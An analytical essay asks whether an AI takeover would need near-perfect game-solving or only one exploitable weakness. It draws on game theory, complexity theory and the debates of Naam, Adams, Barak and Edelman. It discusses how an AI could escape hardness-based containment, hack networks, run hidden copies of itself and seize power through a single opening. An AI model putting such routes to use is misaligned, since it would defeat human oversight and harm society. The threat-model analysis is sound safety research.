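# Whether seizing power requires solving games or only finding exploitable weaknesses

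## Winning by solving the game and winning by finding a flaw

Seizing power over a society means gaining control of it against the will of people who can react, such as officials, soldiers, rival parties and foreign governments. Some writers believe this requires computing a near-perfect plan that holds up against every response those people might make. Others believe a single exploitable weakness is enough, such as a garrison commander who will change sides or an unsecured computer network. The disagreement has become more important with artificial intelligence, because some writers argue that the planning problem is too hard for any machine and that this difficulty would protect humanity from an AI takeover.

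The dispute draws on game theory, which is about choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and computational complexity theory, which is about how much work it takes to solve a problem. In both fields, some everyday words have narrow technical meanings.

### Games, equilibria and exploitability

A *game* is any situation in which each side's result depends on what the others do, such as chess, an auction, a price war or a coup. A *strategy* is a plan for what a player does in every situation it may meet, and it can include chance, such as playing rock a third of the time. A *best response* is a strategy that does best against given strategies of the other players. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. The mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium.

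A game is *zero-sum* when one player's gain is the other's loss. Every two-player zero-sum game has a *value*, the average result that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does and that a competent opponent can stop the player from exceeding. An equilibrium strategy guarantees that value. *Solving a game* means computing an equilibrium or, in a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with the best guaranteed result.

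A player whose strategy falls short of this leaves an opening, and *exploitability* measures its size. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, a paper on programs that play small poker games, use the standard definition. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

$$\text{exploitability}(s) = \max_{t} u(s,t) - v$$

Here *s* is the player's strategy, *t* ranges over the opponent's possible strategies, *u(s,t)* is the opponent's average payoff, and *v* is the value of the game to the opponent. Exploitability is the average payoff the opponent gets from the best response to *s*, minus *v*. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

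In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, the value of the game is 0, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time. If an opponent instead plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper beats rock in half the rounds, loses to scissors in a quarter and ties the rest, for an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. No strategy does better, so the opponent's exploitability is 0.25. The equilibrium strategy averages 0 against this opponent, as it does against any other.

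Always playing paper has a weakness of its own, however. An opponent who notices it can switch to scissors and win every round.

| Strategy | Average per round against the biased opponent | Average per round if the opponent notices and best-responds |
|---|---|---|
| A third each (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds of the time, the others a sixth each | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

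Each round played after the opponent has caught on loses as much as four earlier rounds gained. Hedging halves both the gain and the risk, so the four-to-one ratio stays the same. In more complex games, hedging can achieve a better ratio. In Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker that researchers use for tests, Li and Huang found a hedged strategy that captured 46% of the available gain against one flawed opponent with only 6% of the exploitability of an all-out best response.

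The analysis above assumes two players with opposed interests. With more players, or with partly shared interests, a player who adopts its own part of an equilibrium generally gets no guarantee if the others depart from theirs. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) therefore applies the idea of a single equilibrium strategy only to two-player zero-sum games. A struggle for control of a country has many players, and most of them share at least an interest in avoiding famine and civil war. Neither the attackers nor the defenders have a strategy like "a third each" that guarantees them a result. Such cases need looser terms. A *flaw* is a feature of the defender's strategy or system that lets some attack do better than it could against a sound defence, and an *exploit* is a particular course of action that takes advantage of a flaw.

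### Options that are good enough

An attacker looking for an exploit does not need the best one. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon modeled how a person chooses when they stop at an adequate option. Economic theory at the time assumed a chooser who could attach a payoff to every outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently, and know the outcome of each option, or at least the probabilities of its possible outcomes. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in situations of any complexity.

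In Simon's alternative, the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examines options one at a time, and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. A house seller who has set a minimum price accepts the first offer above it. A chess player who finds a forced mate plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Neither has to rank all the options. In a second paper a year later, Simon gave the name *satisficing* to searching until an option is good enough and then stopping.

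Satisficing can greatly reduce the number of lines a chess player has to examine. White picks a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, goes through Black's possible replies, and drops the move if one of them spoils the win. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. In the two positions he tried, satisficing cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

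Even in this example, White still has to consider Black's replies. A player who satisfices doesn't have to compare all of its own options, but the one it chooses must still work against the opponent's response. Simon noted that satisficing simplifies chess only if a good share of won positions can be recognized as won, which depends on the game. There may also be no satisfactory option. Simon's remedy was that people lower their standards when the search goes badly, as a seller lowers the asking price. Someone who wants control of a state may have less room to do that, because a partly successful coup can leave them worse off than no coup at all.

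*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) applies this idea to current AI agents. These agents generally cannot compute the best plan over all possible futures, so they have to produce one that looks adequate given their information and resources.

### Hard to find and hard to rule out

Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, can address whether an adequate option is easy to find. The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call such methods "efficient". The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer has short evidence that can be checked efficiently. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math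 secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the difference with Sudoku, where filling in a grid can be painstaking but checking a completed one takes seconds.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives a larger example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose someone with access to the whole Facebook network wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, since it contains only 44,850 pairs. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups, and there are far too many to try. Tens of thousands of other problems, including finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are equivalent to this one in that an efficient method for any of them would yield efficient methods for all.

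This example also limits Simon's point, because being content with an adequate answer does not make one easy to find. Any group of 300 mutual friends will do, so the task is already satisficing, but it is still hard in general.

The class *coNP*, the counterpart of NP, contains the problems for which a *no* answer has short, checkable evidence. One example is "Does every group of 300 users include two who are not friends?" A single group of 300 mutual friends proves that the answer is no, but no one knows of a kind of short evidence that could prove every yes. A defender who asks "Is this system free of flaws?" faces the same kind of question whenever an attack is quick to check. One working attack refutes the claim of safety, while proving safety may require ruling out every attack. This asymmetry favors the attacker, but the attacker still has to find a working attack.

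Planning against an opponent can be harder than any problem in NP, because the evidence that a plan wins may have to cover every possible reply. But linear programming, a standard method, efficiently solves two-player zero-sum games that are small enough to write out as a table of payoffs. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) uses it on a random game with 30 options for each side. Solving a game is harder when the table is astronomically large, as in chess, or when the game is not zero-sum, in which case computing an equilibrium falls under a separate complexity class called PPAD.

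It also matters which instances of a problem are hard. *Worst-case hardness* means that no efficient method is believed to solve every instance, though many instances may be easy. The friendship problem, for example, is easy if the network consists of separate clubs whose members are friends with everyone in their own club and nobody else, because counting one member's friends in each club gives the answer. *Average-case hardness* is stronger and means that typical instances, drawn from a stated distribution, are hard too. Encryption needs something close to this, because a code that is hard to break for only a few keys leaves most users unprotected.

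No one has proved whether P and NP are the same class, but most computer scientists believe they differ. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that VP and VNP are different. The VP and VNP problem is an analogue of the P and NP problem for computations built only from addition and multiplication, and researchers have regarded it as a warm-up for that problem since the late 1970s. Aaronson now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far", according to Basu and Sabin. Fortnow does not expect to live to see one.

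A proof that P ≠ NP would give a defender only limited assurance. It would establish that no efficient method solves every instance of problems like the friendship search, but as Fortnow points out, practical solvers and neural networks could still do fine on the instances that people care about. A proof that P = NP would not guarantee an attacker success either, because it might not provide a method fast enough to use. Both results would be about whole families of problems, while an attack on one particular government or computer system is a single instance.

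### Existence, cost and lasting power

People debating whether an attacker must solve the game often conflate three questions: whether a flaw exists, what resources are needed to find it, and whether using it yields lasting power. Answering one does not settle the others.

The existence of a flaw is usually the easiest part to grant. Any strategy with an exploitability above zero has a flaw by definition, and it would be surprising if a real government or company had none. But an attacker who knows only that some flaw exists can't act on it.

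The effort needed to find a flaw varies a great deal, even in rock-paper-scissors. The obvious method is to count moves. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds, against whom it makes sense to play more scissors. A milder bias takes more rounds to confirm. The opponent who plays rock half the time will play about five rocks in ten rounds, but a balanced player will play five or more about one time in five, so ten rounds are weak evidence. After 100 rounds the difference is hard to miss. Counting can also fail to reveal a huge flaw. An opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation has the same move frequencies as equilibrium play, but anyone who spots the pattern can win every round.

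Li and Huang ran into the same difficulty in Leduc hold'em with opponents who strayed slightly from equilibrium at many points in the game. A cautious rule that required firm proof of profit before fully exploiting an opponent never fully exploited any of the 12 opponents of this type in their main test, and it kept losing chips on its probes in the meantime.

Sometimes a player lacks information that no amount of watching or computing can supply. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) considers a player who sees the opponent's moves but never learns who won a round. The opponent might be playing ordinary rock-paper-scissors and always choosing the move that beats the player's last one. Or it might be playing a version with wins and losses swapped, and always choosing the move that loses to the player's last one under those rules. The two opponents behave identically, and a player who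 knew which one it faced could win nearly every round. Without that knowledge, it cannot guarantee an average payoff above zero, because every move that wins in one case loses in the other.

Exploiting one weakness may not be enough to keep power, because defenders can adapt. A forced mate ends a chess game, so a player who finds one doesn't have to worry about what the opponent does afterward. In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper against an opponent who favors rock wins some rounds, but the opponent may then become an *adaptive defender*, one that changes its strategy after seeing an attack. An attempt to seize power is like the forced mate if its first success removes the defenders' ability to respond. If they can regroup and repair the flaw, the attacker has to find another one and anticipate how they will change in the meantime. This requires some of the planning that exploiting a single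 weakness seemed to avoid.

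## The argument over whether hard problems would stop an AI takeover

An early version of the claim that hard problems would hold AI back concerned self-improvement rather than seizing power. Some writers expected an AI that could design a better AI to start a chain of rapid improvements, which they called the singularity. By early 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam had answered them in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, an updated version of the first post, Naam considered a sudden takeoff unlikely even if someone built a strong AI.

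Naam's main reason was that, for many problems, the work needed to solve them grows much faster than their size. Gwern quotes Naam's example of computational chemistry in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay against this reasoning. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need four times the work for a problem twice the size. If designing intelligence is similar, Naam argued, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

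That figure is wrong. When the work grows with the square of the result, doubling the designer's ability multiplies the result by √2, or about 1.41. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, that AI can build one with an intelligence of about 2.83, which is 141% of its own. Naam seems to have divided by √2 instead of multiplying.

The corrected model still puts a limit on growth. Suppose each generation has the same time and hardware to design the next one. Then

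$$I_{n+1} = 2\sqrt{I_n}$$

and intelligence rises from 1 to 2, 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, leveling off at 4. If the work grew only in proportion to the result, intelligence would double with every generation. Naam's second post used a reader's spreadsheet to compare such cases, and almost any steeper growth in difficulty prevented a runaway. Gwern objects that the spreadsheet holds computing resources fixed, while a capable AI could go and get more. Improvement that levels off can also do so well above the human level. In this example it ends at four times the ability of the whole original team.

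Naam's argument needs further steps before it limits what an AI could do in the world. Gwern fills them in roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
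4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The argument implies that even very capable AI would have only small effects. Applied to a takeover, it depends mostly on its fourth step, which is doubtful. Gwern points out that a horse that wins by a fraction of a second takes the whole prize. A struggle for control of a state can be similar. Hertling (2014) also replied to Naam, in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, and compared the question to estimating the number of alien civilizations by multiplying a series of poorly known probabilities.

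### Boxing in an AI with hard problems

Keith Adams, who helped start the AI research lab FAIR in 2013, applies hardness more directly to the danger from AI. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, published on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, Adams (2026) opposes extreme measures such as nationalizing the AI industry or banning whole branches of research.

Adams argues that nobody can prove theorems about what a superintelligent system could do, because "intelligence" has no technical definition. Complexity theory, however, defines hard problems precisely, and its results hold for any program, however clever its designer. Adams's examples are finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Cryptographers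 already use hard problems to stop attackers from reading messages without the key. Adams concludes that people could build boxes around AI "that no intelligence can escape", and that natural hard problems would confine an AI even if nobody built a box.

This conclusion assumes that an AI seeking power would have to solve one of these problems, but Adams does not defend that assumption. Adams names no route to power that a hard problem blocks, and admits to having no worked-out translation from cryptography to AI safety. Adams says natural hard problems confine people in the same way. But a limit that applies equally to both sides doesn't determine which side wins, and people have always managed to take power from one another under those limits.

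A deliberately built box is more promising, because its designers can choose a problem that is hard for the attacker but easy for anyone with the key. The box works only if the attacker can't bypass the problem, and attackers often bypass encryption by stealing keys or exploiting faulty software.

### Ways around worst-case hardness

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson made a related point years before Adams's essay, in a passage that Gwern quotes. Aaronson notes that if P and NP differ, the resulting limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as computers. He argues that robots could defeat humanity without an efficient method for every problem in NP. They would need only imperfect rules of thumb, or heuristics, that are "better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution.

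Programs greatly surpass human players at Go, even though working out who should win from a given position is possibly harder than any problem in NP. They can do so without computing perfect play because humans can't compute it either. The example is limited as an argument about takeovers, since a Go professional has no computer to help during a match, while the people defending a society would.

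Gwern lists seven ways around hardness results. An agent can use a randomized method that is sometimes wrong, and repeat it until an error is very unlikely. It can rely on typical cases being easier than the worst case, specialize in the kind of input it meets, or accept an approximate answer. It can change the problem, as warehouse operators do when they put lines or barcode tags on the floor so that robots can always track their position. The hardness result may not apply, or may rest on a false conjecture. And an AI can take on useful problems that no human would attempt.

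Adams's first example shows how well such methods can work. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour for lists of up to 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. An attacker planning shipments or troop movements would hardly need a better route than that.

Relying on typical cases is less safe against an opponent. Gwern mentions Quicksort, a popular method for sorting lists. It is usually very fast, but on certain lists its running time grows with the square of the length, so someone who can choose the lists can use them to slow down a computer system. Similarly, a defender who knows which problems an attacker finds hard may be able to create more of them. Encryption does this systematically, but a government facing a plot may not know which problems the plotters have to solve.

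*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. The result implies that for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard technique provides. Accepting an approximate answer therefore doesn't always avoid the hardness. But this is also a worst-case result, and it doesn't affect the quality of the 1.9-million-city tour.

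The other result removed a hardness assumption. Adams's second example, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, has a standard version called 3-SAT. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, said that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps on formulas with *n* variables, for some fixed *c* above zero. Late in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof that this is false. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent is roughly

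$$\frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}$$

which grows more slowly than *n*, though only a little. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation a month later.

The refutation is far from showing that P = NP. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. But it does show that an AI can overturn assumptions about what is hard. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two main reasons for believing that P and NP differ. Many people have looked for efficient methods for the hardest problems in NP and failed, and an efficient method for one of them would make every problem in NP easy. The post grants that the first reason isn't mathematical evidence, and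 it is weaker still against an AI attacker if everyone who tried and failed was human. Anyone who builds Adams's box has to trust that the AI inside won't find a method that people missed.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, take a middle position in *From AGI to ASI*. They accept that complexity theory limits even a superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. But they add that these limits often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do much better in practice. They also say it is hard to tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing aging. It is also hard to tell from them whether one could take over a country.

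Genewein and colleagues also give some support to Aaronson's emphasis on heuristics. Brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, no matter how much computing power it gets, and progress has come from better ways of deciding what to search. An AI's advantage in a struggle for power would thus depend on how well it judges people and institutions, which complexity theory doesn't address.

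### Strategy in a chaotic world

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a case in 2022 that concerns exactly this kind of judgment and doesn't rely on worst-case hardness. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they accept for the sake of argument that an AI will exist that is far better than today's humans in many fields. They distinguish short-term goals, such as writing a program to a specification, from long-term goals, such as raising a company's value over a decade. People can judge a program on its merits as soon as it is finished, but they can't judge a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. The core of the argument is:

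1. The further ahead anyone plans, the less extra intelligence helps, because the world is chaotic and contains many people who are hard to predict.
2. Taking over the world is a long-term goal. It might require founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret.
3. The AI's opponents would be humans with powerful short-term AI to help them, not humans as they are today.

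They conclude that an AI pursuing long-term goals would probably have no overwhelming advantage over its opponents.

Barak and Edelman's best evidence for the first step is weather forecasting. Complex models do much better than simple ones when forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks at longer ranges until a simple baseline does as well. Barak and Edelman see a similar pattern in economic forecasting.

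Their other evidence is weaker. In data from Swedish army entrance tests, male doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while male chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above it. If information-processing ability were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But a chief executive also needs things like charisma and luck. Selecting for those lowers the average test score of the people chosen, even if more intelligence would help every one of them. Differences among humans are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

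A power struggle also differs from the weather because someone seeking power can often influence what they are trying to predict, while a forecaster can't influence a storm. Gwern quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A plotter who can't predict how a general will react may be able to cut the general's communications. Some advantages also accumulate without much foresight, because money, computing power and allies are useful in almost any future. Barak and Edelman could answer that gathering such resources takes only simple rules that humans also know. That answer is reasonable for general strategy, but it doesn't cover cases where one side gathers resources much faster.

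Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other consisting entirely of AI. An AI adviser can explain a proposal, such as selling at a loss to gain market share, in terms that people can check. An AI chief executive with a strategy beyond human understanding would need blind trust, because the only justification might be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies work well in a chaotic world, or that a sensible board would accept them.

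The essay *Foom & Doom 1* argues that although existing AI can't found a business and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, future AI systems could, because humans do such things without help from any other kind of being. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks complexity theory rules out an AI chief executive, because human executives face the same complexity. But it doesn't answer Barak and Edelman, who accept that such an AI may be possible and doubt only that it would be much better than a human with AI advisers.

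The line between short-term and long-term work may not be clear enough to support Barak and Edelman's argument. A commenter on their essay pointed out that scientists also pursue long programs with uncertain results. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, but nobody could be sure it would help until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. AI has also taken on longer tasks since 2022. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Barak and Edelman could still call this short-term work, since engineers can test the result, but it takes far more steps than the chess games and bridge designs they had in mind.

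### If one opening is enough

Another reader objected that an AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that every strategy fails. This is the asymmetry between finding a flaw and ruling out all flaws. The objection is fair against the essay's confident title, though the text presents its claims as likely, not proven. The objection also leaves open whether such a strategy exists and how hard it would be to find.

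The argument from chaos is much weaker if an attacker needs no long plan. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass humans at hacking, which is a short-term task by their definition because the attacker soon learns whether an attempt has worked. Instead of making ten-year plans, an AI with no special talent for them could break into computer networks, run hidden copies of itself there, and decide what to do next when it sees the results.

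Their third step still holds, because defenders would have hacking tools too and could use them to find and repair flaws first, or to produce much more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect both attackers and defenders to use far more AI as it gets cheaper. Humans might also win allies more easily, since people have more reason to trust a human-led coalition than an AI acting alone.

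But the two sides face different tasks even with equal tools. The attacker needs only one unrepaired system, and a repair protects only those who install it. The defenders also need AI tools that do what they ask. If the tools are unreliable or work against their users, humans aided by AI may be weaker than Barak and Edelman assume.

Barak and Edelman also argue that a takeover requires an AI more powerful than humans equipped with all their future AI tools. They conclude that it could happen only if AIs with long-term goals completely outclass other AIs in several key domains. This would follow if the two sides met in an open contest of strength. But an attacker that exploits a flaw needs only a large enough advantage at one point, for long enough to stop the others from responding. It doesn't have to be stronger overall, and the leaders of many coups weren't.

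Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne state the belief that an advanced AI would find such an opening as an explicit assumption. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), they write that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one at a game if winning is possible. This is plausible for chess, where the rules are known and a program can practice millions of times. It is less certain when the agent lacks information. Rock-paper-scissors players who never learn who won a round have no guarantee that they will win more rounds than they lose, however intelligent they are, even against a beatable opponent. One such case doesn't refute an assumption about what is probable, but it shows that the assumption needs evidence about how much a real attacker could learn before acting.

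An AI's strategy may contain flaws as well. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, proves that under certain conditions a human can outperform any AI in at least one game. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Each time a player continues, the total payoff grows, but the other player gets the chance to stop and take the larger share. In the standard equilibrium, the first player stops at once. In experiments with long versions, most people continue for a while and earn much more. An AI that nearly always stops at once therefore does worse than ordinary people, and one that continues often enough lets a human who knows its strategy take the larger share.

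The human in this proof can read the AI's code, calculate the best response, and remain unpredictable to the AI. Defenders would rarely have all three advantages. Reading the code of a modern AI system doesn't reveal its strategy in any usable form, and calculating the best response might itself be a hard problem. The centipede game also rewards cooperation, so a human who earns more than the AI hasn't necessarily stopped it from doing anything. The result is evidence against the possibility of an AI that never loses at anything, but a takeover doesn't require such an AI.

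The number of times an attacker must succeed also matters. Gwern argues that small advantages compound, citing the chess program Komodo. Against Magnus Carlsen at his best, Komodo's 2016 rating implies an expected score of about 94% per game, and it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. A match helps the stronger player, who can lose a game and still win the match. A secret plot may not allow this, since one failure can expose it. If a plot has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and each has a 94% chance, the chance of completing it is 0.94<sup>20</sup>, or about 29%.

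Small improvements in the success rate of each step still matter a great deal in such a plot. At 90% per step, the chance of completing all 20 steps would be about 12%, and raising the rate to 94% would more than double it. Cutting the number of steps helps even more. A two-step plot at 90% per step succeeds 81% of the time, which gives an attacker a strong reason to look for a single opening that decides the outcome before the defenders can react.

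## How hard it is to solve a game, find a flaw, or prove there is none

Looking for a single weakness makes sense only if finding one takes less work than planning for every response. Complexity theorists have studied how much work it takes to solve a game, to find a flaw in a known strategy, and to prove that a strategy has no flaw. The amount of work depends on the number of players, what they can observe, and whether all the payoffs can be written out.

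### Solving a game from its payoff table

A two-player zero-sum game is easy to solve if its payoffs fit in a table of manageable size. Let *a<sub>ij</sub>* be a player's payoff when it picks option *i* and its opponent picks option *j*. The player needs a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* for each of its options that makes its worst average payoff, *v*, as high as possible:

$$\text{maximize } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i a_{ij} \ge v \ \text{ for every } j, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1, \qquad p_i \ge 0$$

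The conditions are all linear, so they can be solved with linear programming, for which Leonid Khachiyan found an efficient method in 1979. Both sides in a contest this simple can therefore compute perfect play, and neither can rely on the game being too complex for the other to solve.

In a zero-sum game, a player can prepare for the worst, because whatever is worst for one side is best for the other. When the players' interests partly overlap, a player instead has to predict what its opponent will want to do. That depends on the probabilities with which the player chooses its own moves, which depend in turn on the prediction. Nash proved that some set of strategies is consistent in this way, but the proof gives no efficient method for finding it.

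The complexity class *PPAD*, which Christos Papadimitriou introduced in 1991, covers problems like this, which certainly have a solution that may be hard to find. The standard example is End of the Line, which Rubinstein (2018) defines in *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games*. The puzzle has 2<sup>n</sup> points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out, so the points form separate lines, loops and isolated points. One short program computes the next point after any given point, and another computes the previous one. The solver is given the start of one line and has to find any other point where a line starts or ends.

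Such a point must exist, because the known line can't go on forever or run back into itself. But following the line may take almost 2<sup>n</sup> steps. If *n* is 100, a computer that takes a trillion steps a second could need 40 billion years. PPAD contains the search problems that translate efficiently into this puzzle. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD translates efficiently into it.

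Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four players, and two other teams soon extended the proof to three. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved the same for two-player games, which many researchers had still hoped would be easy. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) presents that proof and shows that two natural ways around the difficulty also fail.

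One way to try to make the problem easier is to accept a small error. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and each player has *n* options. Finding strategies from which nobody can gain more than 1/*n* by switching is still PPAD-complete, and the same is true if any other fixed power of *n* replaces *n*. If the error stays constant as the game grows, there is a faster method, but it isn't practical. Its running time is roughly *n* raised to the power (log *n*)/ε², where ε is the error. With 1,000 options and an error of 0.1, that exponent is about 690.

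Random two-player games can be solved efficiently, so hard games might be rare. But Chen and colleagues proved that small random changes to the payoffs of a hard game don't generally make it easy, unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient randomized method. This makes the hardness more robust than an ordinary worst-case result, though it doesn't show that any particular political struggle is a hard game.

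The distinction between zero-sum and other games also matters less with three players. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff offsets the other two's combined gain or loss. Solving three-player zero-sum games is therefore at least as hard as solving two-player games in general.

An attacker would also want an equilibrium that benefits it, and most may not. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, proved that deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that gives a particular player at least a certain payoff is NP-hard. They turn a logical formula into a game in which each player has a default option. If both choose it, they are in an equilibrium where each gets a payoff of 0. An equilibrium where each gets 1 exists only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, so anyone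 who could efficiently tell whether the better equilibrium exists could also efficiently tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

Defenders may have an easier task if they can publicly commit to a strategy. For example, a government might announce how often it patrols each site, and the attacker would then choose its best response. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a survey of links between game theory and machine learning, describes how hard it is to find the best commitment. With two players and a payoff table, it takes one linear program for each of the attacker's options. The problem becomes NP-hard with three or more players, or if the defender doesn't know which of several types of attacker it faces.

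### Planning when nobody sees everything

A payoff table leaves out much of what makes real conflicts difficult, such as long sequences of moves and allies who know different things. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies a team whose members all want the same outcome. Each member sees only its own observations and acts on them by following a plan the team made in advance. The task is to decide whether any joint plan achieves a given average total reward.

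They proved that this is *NEXP-complete* for teams of two or more, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class NEXP. NEXP is a much larger version of NP, in which the evidence for a yes answer can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The number of possible plans gives some idea of the difficulty. By Garrido-Merchán's figures, a single agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step has about two million plans for three steps. For five steps, the number of plans has 103 digits.

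The proof uses a puzzle about whether a set of square tiles can cover an enormous grid when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turn this into a task for two agents. Each agent sees one randomly chosen position in the grid and has to name a tile for it without knowing what the other saw. They lose if the two tiles could not both belong to the same valid tiling. They can be sure of never losing only if both follow one valid tiling of the whole grid. For a grid about a million squares wide, 80 coin flips are enough to choose the two positions, but the agents' plan has to cover about a trillion squares.

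This hardness is more certain than that of PPAD-complete or NP-complete problems. Most experts believe that PPAD-complete problems have no efficient method, but nobody has proved it. Mathematicians have proved that NEXP contains problems that no efficient method can solve, so no discovery, by a human or an AI, will produce an efficient method that solves every instance of the team planning problem exactly.

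The theorem assumes that the team knows exactly how its actions affect the world, and that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states the world can be in. It concerns exact answers in the worst case. It also assumes that the members can't pool what they see. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a channel that makes every observation public turns the team into a single planner with an easier problem. But Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that merely adding communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problems they studied. These findings are compatible because limits or penalties on messages can keep the team from sharing everything.

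Goldman and Zilberstein also identified team problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to P. Some are easy because one member's actions don't affect what the others face and the team is working toward a definite goal. Plotters who are afraid to contact one another, or army units that have lost touch with headquarters, may face a hard version. Copies of an AI that can exchange everything they know would avoid this obstacle.

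An opposing team makes planning harder still. *Competition adds complexity*, by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, considers whether one of two competing teams with partial information has a strategy with a positive average reward. This problem is complete for NEXP<sup>NP</sup>, a class that contains NEXP and is probably larger. The problem is harder because a plan counts as good only if the other team has no effective counterplan, and a counterplan may itself be enormous. Allen's *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* reaches the same result under a particular definition of rational competition.

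These results support part of the argument that AI can't reliably outmaneuver humanity. An attacker that insisted on a plan with an exact guarantee against every counterplan would have no efficient general method for finding one.

### Finding a flaw in a known strategy

Most of this difficulty disappears if the attacker knows the defenders' strategy and that strategy doesn't change. The attacker can then treat the defenders as part of the environment, which, Garrido-Merchán notes, turns the game into a planning problem for one agent. That problem is in P if the agent can see everything relevant, and complete for PSPACE if it can't. PSPACE is contained in NEXP, and experts believe it is smaller. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, study how to play optimally against a fixed opponent in card games like poker. The simplification fails once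 the defenders adapt, and an attacker who doesn't know their strategy has to learn it first.

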